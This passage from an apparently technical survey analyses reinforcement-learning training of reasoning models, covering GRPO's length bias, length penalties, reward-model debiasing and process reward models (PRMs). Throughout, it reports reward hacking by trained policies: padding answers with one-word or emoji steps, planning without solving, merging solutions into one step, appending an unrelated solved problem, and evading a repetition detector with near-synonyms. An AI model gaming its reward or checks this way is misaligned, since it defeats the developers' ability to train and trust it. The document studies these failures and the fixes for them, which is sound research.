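### A length term in the update formula

Responses can also grow when the grader is a plain answer checker. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage and then divides by the length of the response. Leaving out the parts that limit the size of each update, it changes the policy's parameters in the direction

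$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t}).$$

Here $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $|o_i|$ the number of tokens in response $i$, and $A_i$ its advantage. The term $\nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t})$ is the direction of change that makes token $t$ of that response more probable. Liu and colleagues derive the gradient of the average reward, which does not include division by $|o_i|$. With the division, a penalty of 1 comes to 0.01 per token for a wrong answer of 100 tokens, but only 0.001 for one of 1,000.

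| Response | Push on each token, GRPO | Push on each token, without the length term |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −0.001 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −0.01 | −0.001 |

(The last column divides by 1,000 for every response.) In effect, GRPO favours short right answers over long right ones, and long wrong answers over short wrong ones.

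The two preferences don't necessarily make responses longer overall. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so if right and wrong responses have the same mix of lengths, the preferences cancel, as the +0.01 and −0.01 do in the table. The length term should matter most when the policy can detect from its text so far that an attempt is failing. It can then learn to extend failing attempts and end the others early.

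*Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that hard training questions lengthen responses because they produce more wrong ones. But a larger number of wrong responses doesn't by itself give them more total weight than the right ones, since each then carries a smaller penalty. If 4 of 16 responses are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the two groups' advantages total 6.9 and −6.9. However, a policy that has learned to ramble when it can't solve a question will do so more often on hard questions, so the paper's conclusion may still hold for a different reason.

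The cancellation disappears if training uses only one kind of response. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO favours shorter responses when it trains only on right answers and longer ones when it trains only on wrong answers. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler method trained on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than a version trained only on right ones.

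Liu and colleagues found the same division by length in five popular open-source implementations of PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. Some of the projects that used PPO to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in response length therefore had the bias too.

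### What happened when researchers removed the term

Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the response length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with each version, using an answer check as the reward. At first, responses grew along with the reward in both runs. After the reward began to level off, they kept growing only under GRPO. On five benchmarks, the model trained with Dr. GRPO wrote much shorter wrong answers, and its accuracy was about the same.

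The wrong answers were shorter, as the cancellation argument predicts. But Dr. GRPO changes two things at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the length term. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* repeats an experiment with the corrected formula and reports the same performance trends, which suggests that the bias affects length more than accuracy.

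DAPO, another successor to GRPO, weights every token equally across all responses, so a token in a long wrong answer no longer counts less than one in a short wrong answer. *λ-GRPO* (2025) describes both DAPO and Dr. GRPO as heuristics that only partly reduce length bias, and proposes learning how to weight tokens. But if some of the added length is useful, a better formula should not remove all of it.

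### When longer reasoning earns its length

A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so a calculation with many dependent steps may be possible only if the model writes down intermediate results. The puzzle experiments in the previous section showed this directly: on some tasks, models trained to reason ended up performing much better than those trained to answer at once. The early growth under Dr. GRPO is weaker evidence because, although length and reward rose together without the length term, the longer text may not have caused the improvement.

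Comparing a model's long responses with its short ones is a poor test of whether length helps, because a question's difficulty can affect both length and accuracy. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, and writes 2,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 50% right. Longer responses then look worse, even if limiting the model to 200 tokens on the hard questions would lower its accuracy on them to 10%. Liu and colleagues found more self-reflection in R1-Zero than in its base model, which already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. They also found that responses with self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate than those without it, but this comparison has the same problem. A model that reflects more on harder questions would produce the same pattern even if reflecting helped.

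A better test changes the length while keeping the question and the model the same:

1. Let the model write its full chain for each question and record its accuracy.
2. Stop each chain after a quarter, half and three quarters of its tokens, and make the model answer immediately. Also make it answer with no chain at all.
3. Delete suspected padding from the middle of the chain, or replace the chain with a shorter rewrite, and measure accuracy again.
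4. Give the shortened chain to another reader and check whether it still establishes the answer.

Suppose accuracy is 30% with no chain of thought, 55% after half of it, 80% after three quarters and still 80% at the end. The first three quarters raise accuracy by 50 percentage points on these questions, and the last quarter adds nothing. If accuracy were 80% from the start, the model wouldn't need the chain. Boppana and colleagues' early-stopping result suggests that much of DeepSeek-R1's later text on GPQA-Diamond also did little for accuracy.

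Cutting text from the reasoning to test whether it is padding has two weaknesses. A model may do badly after an interruption because it has never seen one in training, which makes idle text look useful. Deleting a check also leaves the answer unchanged whenever the work was already correct, which makes the check look idle. If checks correct 2% of answers, a test with 100 questions would show about two changes, which could easily be chance. With 500 questions there would be about ten. If all ten went from right to wrong, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because ten changes that were equally likely to go either way would all go the same way only about 1 time in 500.

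The fourth item is necessary because a reader may need a line that doesn't affect the model's accuracy. A model that recalls 16/64 = 1/4 would be just as accurate without the line about dividing by 16, but a reader would need that line to follow the argument, so it is not padding.

### Charging for length

The most direct remedy is to subtract a charge for each token from the reward. With an answer check and a charge of $\lambda$ per token, the reward becomes

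$$R = R_{\text{answer}} - \lambda \,|o|.$$

Extra tokens then raise the expected reward only if they increase the chance of a right answer by more than $\lambda$ times their number. Suppose the model can't solve a hard problem in a few words, but solves it 10% of the time with 5,000 tokens. Long attempts raise the expected reward only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.00002. If $\lambda$ is higher, the model gets more reward on average by giving up and writing a short wrong answer.

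A length penalty that small does little to reduce padding. By the tilting formula with $\beta = 0.02$, 500 tokens of padding would lower the reward by 0.01 and make the padded response only about 1.6 times rarer relative to the same response without padding. Penalizing length only in correct answers would help, because a wrong answer would then gain nothing by being short. The penalty can also be larger on questions where short attempts already succeed.

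Length penalties have had mixed results with learned reward models. Singhal and colleagues added one to training from human feedback, and the reward did not rise on two of their three datasets. On the third, responses shrank from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the unpenalised policy 56% of the time. Much of the reward in these settings came from length, so a penalty removed most of what the policy could improve.

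Zheng and colleagues got a milder result when they used a PRM to choose among 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B. Adding a length penalty shortened the chosen solutions by about 10% on average over two benchmarks, with little change in accuracy (57.9% to 58.2%). (The paper gives two figures for accuracy on MATH with the penalty alone, 44.8% and 43.2%, but only 44.8% fits the 58.2% average.) This does not show whether a policy could learn to reason more briefly, because the PRM was choosing among solutions that were already complete.

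### Debiasing the reward model

A more targeted approach tries to remove the effect of length from the reward model's scores. CoLD adds a second model, the bias estimator, whose output $b$ tracks step length. For a PRM score $r$ and a step of $\ell$ tokens, the corrected score can be written as

$$r^* = (r - c)\,\sigma(b) - \alpha\,\ell,$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes $b$ into the range from 0 to 1, and $c$ and $\alpha$ are constants that the developer sets. With joint training of the PRM and the estimator, the full method chose solutions that were 41% shorter than those the original PRM chose and raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 61.5%. With two weaker policies, accuracy rose by only about one point.

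The algebra doesn't guarantee that the formula subtracts the part of the score due to length, as Zheng and colleagues say it does. The estimator's training rewards a strong correlation with length in either direction, and when $r$ is above $c$, a larger $\sigma(b)$ raises the corrected score. The first term could therefore favour short steps or long ones, depending on how the training turns out. The results are evidence that the method worked in these tests, but they don't confirm that it worked by removing the effect of length.

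Fein and colleagues instead edit the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations for verbose correct solutions, subtract the average for short ones, and treat the difference as the direction representing verbosity. They scale this direction to a vector $p$ of length 1 and replace each activation $h$ with $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$ before the model computes its score. In the earlier table, the edit recovers most of the lost accuracy for three of the four newer models but makes no significant difference for Skywork-Llama-8B.

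The correction did less when the reward models chose among 64 solutions to new GSM8K questions, raising average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the old DeBERTa model, which went from 32.8% to 36.4%. Accuracy barely changed for the other four, as expected, since length hardly affected how they scored solutions to the same question.

### Where the pressure goes next

Even a successful correction for length can make another bias worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on general instructions. The reward was Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, with four random seeds per setting. The penalty shortened responses, but the trained model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly on TriviaQA, while its accuracy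 on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning alone didn't cause the change.

The tilting formula shows how this can happen. Suppose long answers tend to be more hedged. In the reference model, 40% of answers are long and hedged, 10% long and confident, 10% short and hedged, and 40% short and confident. The reward model adds 0.04 for a long answer and 0.04 for a confident one. At $\beta = 0.02$, optimisation raises the share of confident answers from 50% to 73%. If the developer removes the length bonus and changes nothing else, that share rises to 88%. The length bonus had limited the increase in confident answers because it also favoured long, hedged ones.

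Skywork-Llama-8B has a bias of this kind. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the model preferred them to wrong answers 27 percentage points less often on average. This makes Lamparth and colleagues' explanation plausible, although other things may contribute. A length penalty directly discourages hedges because they take up tokens, and a policy trained with one may also leave out reasoning that it needs to recall a fact.

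Testing the corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can distinguish a real improvement from a bias that has moved elsewhere, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. The damage occurs in responses that the policy writes after training, which the set does not include. A test can also mislead in a simpler way. In Fein and colleagues' results, an earlier correction reduced the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 over a pooled set of responses, but within individual prompts, where selection takes place, the correlation went from 0.10 to 0.12.

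Lamparth and colleagues recommend running best-of-N selection or training with at least two different policies, then measuring correctness and changes in length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They reviewed 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none reported the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone and had not shifted elsewhere. The evidence that length corrections work is therefore weaker than the accuracy figures suggest.

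Their experiment used a learned reward model on general instructions, and the risk is different when the main reward comes from an answer checker. If a length penalty makes the model less accurate, the model earns less from the checker on the training questions, so training favours keeping the reasoning it needs to answer correctly, but not text that only a reader needs. A length penalty could therefore remove justification along with padding, leaving an accurate model whose short chains no longer show why its answers are correct.

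## How does a policy exploit rewards paid step by step?

Padding raises the reward when step scores are added up, as with the padded marble response, and it can do so even if the grader gives the extra steps low scores. Gao and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on maths problems with PPO. The reward was the answer check plus a PRM's score for every step. They had trained the PRM on labels from counted continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*.

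The model wrote more steps per response as training went on, and many of the added steps were a single word or an emoji. On a question about the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained model wrote five ordinary steps, which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later in the same response, it wrote "Step ready." (0.12), "Step nothing." (0.13) and a step with only an emoji (0.20). The whole response earned a reward of 146.42, which would take more than a thousand filler steps at about 0.13 each. After one pass through the training questions, accuracy on the MATH test set had fallen from 25% to 11%. Training with only the answer check as the reward raised it from 25% to 31%.

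The PRM gave "Step nothing." a low score of 0.13, but that is above zero, and the reward didn't limit the number of steps. A right answer was worth 5 in these runs, so 39 filler steps were worth more than solving the problem.

### Other ways to combine the scores

Other rules for combining step scores remove this exploit but allow another. Three chains illustrate this. Chain A has the five ordinary steps from the example, with scores of 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93. Chain B is chain A followed by 1,000 filler steps that each score 0.13. Chain C is one empty sentence, such as "Let us solve this carefully," with an assumed score of 0.99.

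| Rule | A: five real steps | B: A plus 1,000 fillers | C: one empty sentence | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.78 | 134.78 | 0.99 | B |
| Mean | 0.956 | 0.134 | 0.99 | C |
| Minimum | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.99 | C |
| Last step | 0.93 | 0.13 | 0.99 | C |
| Product | 0.80 | almost 0 | 0.99 | C |

Chain C contains no answer, so even a modest reward for right answers would put chain A ahead of it. But no fixed answer reward guarantees that A scores higher than B when step rewards are summed, because the policy can always add more filler to B.

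The product also appears in training as a sum of logarithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets the reward for a step to the logarithm of the PRM's probability that the step is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each filler step scored 0.13 lowers the total reward by about 2. Good steps lower it too, so a proof of 100 steps that each score 0.98 has a product of 0.13, the same as a single "Step nothing."

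If the reward is the mean of the step scores, a policy can dilute a bad step by adding safe ones. Suppose a solution has four steps scored 0.95 and a wrong one scored 0.10. Its mean is 0.78, and 20 more steps at 0.95 raise that to 0.92, while the minimum stays at 0.10. Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) compared the mean and the minimum as rewards in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions, using scores from a medical process reward model (PRM) and no answer key. Under the mean, the reward came close to its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. Under the minimum, the reward stayed at about 0.74 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

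A policy can raise its minimum step score by deleting its weakest step, which is why chain C wins in the table, although Fan and colleagues argue that the minimum can rise only when that step improves. Their reward was zero for any response without a readable answer, so chain C would earn nothing, but a policy could still earn reward by writing one safe sentence and then guessing.

Rewards that count correct steps have similar faults. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model against a PRM that writes out its checks. In one version, 40% of the reward depended on the share of steps that the PRM marked correct, and the rest on its overall verdict. The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps, so that a problem it had solved in 19 steps early in training later took 39. If one step is wrong in each solution, the longer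 one raises the correct share from 94.7% to 97.4%, although the error remains.

In another version, Rahman and colleagues divided each step's reward by the number of steps, and the policy responded by putting its whole solution into a single step. With division alone, a fully correct solution would total 1 however many steps it had, but the algorithm also subtracted the average step reward from every step. If that average is 0.1, ten correct steps worth 0.1 each total zero, while a single step worth 1 keeps 0.9.

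Limiting the reward doesn't help if a policy can get the grader to score the wrong problem. When Rahman and colleagues used only the PRM's overall verdict as the reward and set no format rules, the policy attempted the given problem and then appended an unrelated problem it could solve. The PRM gave full reward for the appended solution, and test accuracy fell to almost zero.

The extra steps can be tool calls or repeated critiques as well as lines of maths. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent whose process reward favoured inspection and reflection. After 30 updates, that reward was still rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a policy earned process reward when its critiques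 of a response resembled human ones, and it learned to repeat the same critique. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains more generally that a bonus given at every step can favour longer attempts or delay their end.

### Paying for the weakest step

Developers often rank finished solutions by their lowest step score but train on the sum, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, point out. Their method, PURE, trains on the minimum as well. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the step scores and $w$ the position of the lowest. The return of step $t$, which is the amount that training credits to it, is

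$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

The worst step and all the steps that led up to it share the worst score, and later steps get nothing. To avoid rewriting the training code, Cheng and colleagues replace each score with

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

and add up these new scores as usual. With a small $T$ (they use 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the sum comes close to the minimum.

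One of PURE's training examples shows what this changes. The policy had to rotate a complex number around a point, and wrote three planning steps followed by six calculation steps, some of them wrong. The PRM gives wrong steps negative scores. Adding up the scores from each step onward credits the first planning step with +2.54 and the first wrong step with −1.07, so training makes planning more likely and calculation less likely. PURE's rule, here with $T = 1$, gives those same steps −0.14 and −0.32, so every step becomes less likely, and the first wrong one most of all.

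Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. Training on the sum collapsed at step 25, even when the reward also included an answer check on a tenth of the problems. By step 80, the average score on five benchmarks was about 30, compared with 39.5 before training. Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 steps. It reached the same accuracy as training on answers in about 30% of the steps, and its best checkpoint did about equally well. (The paper gives averages of 49.3 for PURE with the PRM alone and 48.3 for answers alone, but the five scores listed for PURE average 48.3 too.)

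At step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the number of correct answers dropped sharply. The same thing happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone, so the minimum delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it.

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of hacking, including planning without solving and using a single step. The first appeared when they trained a policy on the sum of its step rewards. Asked to add three trigonometric terms, the policy listed seven steps of advice about identities and never calculated a value. The second appeared when they subtracted the average step reward from each step's reward, as Rahman and colleagues' algorithm did. The policy stopped writing the blank lines that separate steps, so the PRM received the whole solution as one step. One such solution gives the median of an isosceles triangle as $\sqrt{545}$, about 23.3, but the correct length is 30.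 Averaging over tokens instead of steps avoided this problem.

Chain C was the hack that appeared under the minimum. The policy wrote "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing, and the PRM gave this a high score because its input at each step doesn't show that no more steps will follow.

Adding an answer check for 800 of the 8,000 problems made training about as stable as checking every answer and using no PRM. It also gave the best average score, 53.3, against 48.3 for training on answers alone. AMC23, a set of 40 competition questions, accounts for 90% of that gain. Accuracy there rose from 60% to 82.5%, or nine more correct answers. On the two other models that Cheng and colleagues trained, the gains were 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the benefit is probably real but smaller than 5 points. All these scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which inflates the results for every method.

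The answer check did not prevent every collapse. In a run on Qwen2.5-7B with the process rewards doubled, long and highly repetitive responses first appeared among those marked correct at step 361. By step 365, no more than five updates later, rewards and accuracy had fallen sharply. Cheng and colleagues conclude that rewarding these responses taught the policy to repeat itself. The timing supports their explanation, although the first repetitive responses could also have been an early symptom of a policy that was already becoming unstable. They tried giving such responses no reward, but the policy then repeated itself in near-synonyms, which their repetition detector missed.

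### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues keep the sum but limit what a policy can gain from it. Write $p_k$ for the PRM's score of step $k$. Their Clip correction subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and caps the result at zero:

$$r_k = \min(p_k - \eta,\; 0).$$

With $\eta = 0.9$, every step in chain A earns 0 and each filler earns −0.77. Chain B's total is −770, while A and C both total zero, so their ranking depends on the answer check. The cap is needed because, if the threshold were subtracted without it, a policy could still gain reward by repeating a step that scores 0.95.

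*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses only penalties in its step-level rules for the same reason. An agent that types commands loses reward for repeating a command, for commands that do nothing, and for turns without any action. Such rules leave no bonus to collect, but they favour doing less. For example, with Clip and an answer check, a policy that can recall the answer has no reason to write a derivation that the PRM might penalise.

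The Delta correction pays differences between neighbouring scores. In a chain of $K$ steps, the final step gets nothing from the PRM, the step before it gets $p_{K-1}$, and every earlier step gets $p_k - p_{k+1}$. The total is then

$$(p_1 - p_2) + (p_2 - p_3) + \dots + (p_{K-2} - p_{K-1}) + p_{K-1} = p_1.$$

Each score after the first appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so everything cancels except the score of the first step. Chain A earns 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.02 + 0.94 + 0 = 0.98. Chain B also earns 0.98, however many fillers it has. Chain C has only a final step, so it earns nothing, though two empty sentences would earn 0.99.

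PPO credits step $k$ with the rewards from that step onward, which by the same cancellation add up to $p_k$, the step's own score. In effect, training raises the score of each step separately, whereas a reward that depended only on the first step would teach the policy little about the others. Normally, crediting a step with the total reward would lead to the same update on average, because a step cannot affect rewards that came before it. Under Delta it can, since a high score for step $k$ lowers the reward of step $k-1$. The limit on the total therefore describes only part of what the policy learns from.

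Delta also leaves a small incentive to keep adding steps. A non-final step earns its own score plus the answer reward, while the final step earns only the answer reward. Applying Clip first removes this incentive, because clipped scores are never positive. Training with Delta alone was still stable in Gao and colleagues' runs.

| Reward | Accuracy, likeliest token each time | Accuracy, random sampling |
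|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Answer check | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer check + ORM score | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Answer check + summed step scores, 1 epoch | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Answer check + normalised step scores, 2 epochs | 29.7% | 27.1% |
| Answer check + normalised step scores, 5 epochs | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Answer check + Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
| Answer check + Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
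| Answer check + both | 31.4% | 28.2% |

(An epoch is one pass through the training questions. Runs without a stated number lasted five.)

The corrections prevented the damage, but it is less clear how much the PRM then added. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, using both corrections beat the answer check alone on MATH by an average of 0.4 points when the model always chose the most likely token, and by 1.2 points with random sampling. One model did slightly worse on the first measure.

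Simpler corrections failed when Gao and colleagues tested them on solutions they had padded by hand. Adding nonsense steps at the end still raised the reward under a length penalty on the steps. Dividing the reward by the number of steps prevented that, but repeating the final answer line enough times still earned more than the original solution.

### Potential-based shaping

Delta resembles an older technique with a stronger guarantee. Potential-based shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state $s$, which here is the question and the text so far. The potential could be an estimate of the chance of reaching the right answer. A step that leads from $s$ to $s'$ earns an extra reward of

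$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of zero once the response is complete, the extra rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the question alone. *TACO* (2026) sets out this argument, which goes back to Ng, Harada and Russell in 1999. Every response to a question gains or loses the same amount, so the ranking of responses does not change.

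Suppose the potential is 0.4 for the question, 0.7 after one good step and 0.9 after another. The steps earn 0.3 and 0.2, and ending the response earns −0.9, for a total of −0.4. If the policy instead makes a mistaken step that lowers the potential from 0.4 to 0.2, the step earns −0.2 and ending there earns another −0.2, so the total is still −0.4. A filler step that leaves the potential unchanged earns 0. Delta differs in that its total is the score of the first step, which the policy chooses, whereas the total here is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the question.

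*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that leaving the optimum unchanged requires a shaping potential that is bounded and zero at the end, and a shaping formula that uses the same discount as the reward. *HarnessMDP* (2026) shows the result as an equation in which the shaped objective equals the original minus a constant. It adds that rewards for particular patterns of action can change the optimum. Its experiments set every potential to zero and reward only the finished task.

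The guarantee also limits how shaping can help. Shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from the value of every next step at $s$, so it doesn't change which step is better or by how much. It can help only by making those values easier to estimate from limited samples. If GRPO assigns one total to each response, shaping has no effect, because it shifts the totals of all responses to a prompt by the same constant, which cancels when they are compared.

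Methods that influence training therefore tend to depart from the conditions for exact shaping. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a score for the quality of the thinking as the potential, and under GRPO the shaping sum becomes a bonus equal to the finished response's score. This bonus can change which response is best, because the potential at the end is not zero and the bonus differs between finished responses, although the paper presents the method as leaving the optimal policy unchanged. *SHAPE* (2026) makes the discount depend on the length of each segment. For example, a long segment with a discount of 0.98 that leaves the potential unchanged at 0.8 loses 0.016. This discourages padding by changing the ranking of responses, which exact shaping would not do.

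Other papers make weaker claims about shaping. *TACO* rewards a tool call by comparing whether the model would answer correctly before and after it. It calls its shaping proof "a soundness argument rather than an end-to-end invariance guarantee", because GRPO's normalisation breaks the exact form of the shaping. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) treats shaping as a guide to what good step rewards should look like, because computing the potential would require the true value of each unfinished proof.

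### Subtracting the mean

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, adapt this theory to PRMs. Their simplest correction subtracts the response's average step reward from each step:

$$F'_t = F_t - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} F_k.$$

The corrected step rewards add up to zero for every response, whatever its length, so only the answer reward is left in the total. In chain B the average is 0.134, so the five real steps earn between 0.80 and 0.85 each and every filler step loses 0.004. A second correction, ADOPS, changes step rewards only where necessary. It raises the rewards of right responses to the level of the best one and lowers those of any wrong response that would otherwise match them.

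Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections on the VersaPRM dataset, which has about 84,000 chains for 5,750 prompts. Each line of a chain has a label of 1 or −1, and a correct answer adds 1 to the total. For each prompt, they checked which chains had the highest total.

| Reward | Right answer, highest total | Right answer, lower total | Wrong answer, highest total | Wrong answer, lower total |
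|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 7.4% | 44.8% | 3.2% | 44.6% |
| Delta | 51.6% | 0.6% | 13.5% | 34.2% |
| Mean subtracted | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |
| ADOPS | 52.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.8% |

Under the original sum, 30% of the chains with the highest total had a wrong answer, which is a real incentive to hack. However, this was an analysis of a fixed dataset, and no policy learned from these rewards. The table shows which existing chains each reward favours, but it can't show what a policy would have written. The zeros for mean subtraction also follow from the formula, because once the step rewards add up to zero, a right chain totals 1 and a wrong one totals 0 in any dataset.

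The 44.8% includes right chains that scored below other right chains, so it is less alarming than it looks. Under Delta, a right chain with a good first line totals 2, and a wrong chain totals at most 1. A wrong chain can therefore rank first only if every right chain for that prompt starts with a bad line, or if the prompt has no right chain, in which case the ranking doesn't reduce accuracy. The table doesn't separate these cases. A wrong chain could not outrank a right one in Gao and colleagues' runs, because a right answer was worth 5 and the first step at most 1.

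### What an unchanged optimum leaves open

A proof that a correction "preserves the optimal policy" applies to the best possible policy, not the one that training reaches. The two can differ under mean subtraction. Suppose a policy adds 1,000 empty sentences, each scored 0.99, to chain A. The average rises to 0.990, so the five real steps now total −0.17 and the empty sentences total +0.17. The whole response still earns zero from the PRM, but an algorithm that credits each step with the sum of rewards from that step onward will credit the start of the padding with +0.17, whereas stopping there would have earned nothing. Under a plain sum, the incentive to pad grows without limit. Here it is small and bounded, and only a training run could show whether it matters.

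The guarantee also preserves any faults in the answer reward. If the checker wrongly accepts some answers, they remain as profitable as before.

The guarantee also doesn't favour valid reasoning. In the table, all the chains that reach the right answer share the highest total under both of Forbes and colleagues' corrections. With a drift penalty, the valid and invalid chains among them therefore keep their starting ratio at the optimum, as they do under a plain outcome reward. This would be true even if the PRM scored every invalid step correctly. A correction that prevents a PRM from doing harm at the optimum also prevents it from helping there. Step scores can make valid reasoning more common at the optimum only if they change which responses are best, and then the result depends on whether the PRM can recognise a valid step.

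## Can a process reward model tell valid reasoning from text that resembles it?

PRMs first proved useful for choosing among finished solutions. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out MATH problems, and their PRM's top choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. The PRM beat both an ORM and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. It ranked a right solution first even on a trigonometry problem that the policy solved about once in a thousand attempts. On 234 questions from exams newer than the model's training data, with 100 solutions each, the PRM chose a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for voting.

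The large PRM and ORM had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also compared smaller reward models trained on identical solutions, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. Models trained on step labels were better at selecting correct solutions than those trained on answer labels, at every amount of data. Part of this advantage came from solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, which an answer check marks as correct. Whole-solution labels worked better when they came from the large PRM than when they came from an answer check.

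The advantage was smaller in a more recent comparison. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used PRMs to choose among eight solutions to each problem, written by a 7-billion-parameter maths model, on seven benchmarks. Majority voting averaged 66.2%, and a perfect selector would have reached 74.7%. Their own 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 67.6%, a gain over voting of 1.4 points out of a possible 8.5. The eight other PRMs of about that size did worse than voting.

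### Why a good selector can be a poor verifier

These tests count only final answers, so a PRM that rejects the struck-out sixes loses a point if it then prefers a tidier solution that ends in 1/3. To measure verification directly, Zhang and colleagues used ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a grader must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the grader's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources.

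| Source of step labels | Training samples | Accuracy, best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations (their own data) | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

In the last three rows, verification F1 falls as selection accuracy rises. The first row doesn't fit this pattern, because Math-Shepherd's data came last on both tests. The selection scores differ so little that their order could be due to chance. The F1 scores differ far more, which selection accuracy did not reveal.

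ProcessBench includes 521 solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. The PRM trained on human labels located the error in about 33% of them, a popular PRM from Skywork in about 17%, and Zhang and colleagues' final PRMs in 56% (7 billion parameters) and 66% (72 billion). These figures pool all 521 solutions, whereas the paper's averages weight each subset equally, including one with only seven solutions. Even the best of these PRMs failed to locate the error in about a third of these solutions, which an answer check would also reward.

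Some PRMs seem to score solutions mostly by the final answer. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually states the answer, and the lowest score largely determines a solution's rank, so these PRMs behave much like ORMs.

The direction of a grader's mistakes matters too. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this with access-control rules, where a program can compute exactly which features of a request determine whether to allow it. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain these decisions by citing features. The exact reward penalised both missing and irrelevant features, and training on it raised the score on new rules from 0.731 to an average of 0.871. They then trained on a faulty reward that checked only whether the cited features were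 enough to settle the decision. The faulty score reached 0.940, while the exact score fell to 0.667. One explanation from late in training cited eight features where three were enough.

For a given rate of ranking mistakes, graders that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low. The amount of damage varied across repeat runs, but scoring too high remained more harmful. None of the graders was a learned PRM, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but does not show how much real PRMs overscore explanations.

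### Editing the text and the logic separately

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested learned PRMs under increasing pressure by editing solutions, then searching for token strings that raise the score, and finally training policies on the score alone. They tested two Skywork PRMs, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. A Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success after each step, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

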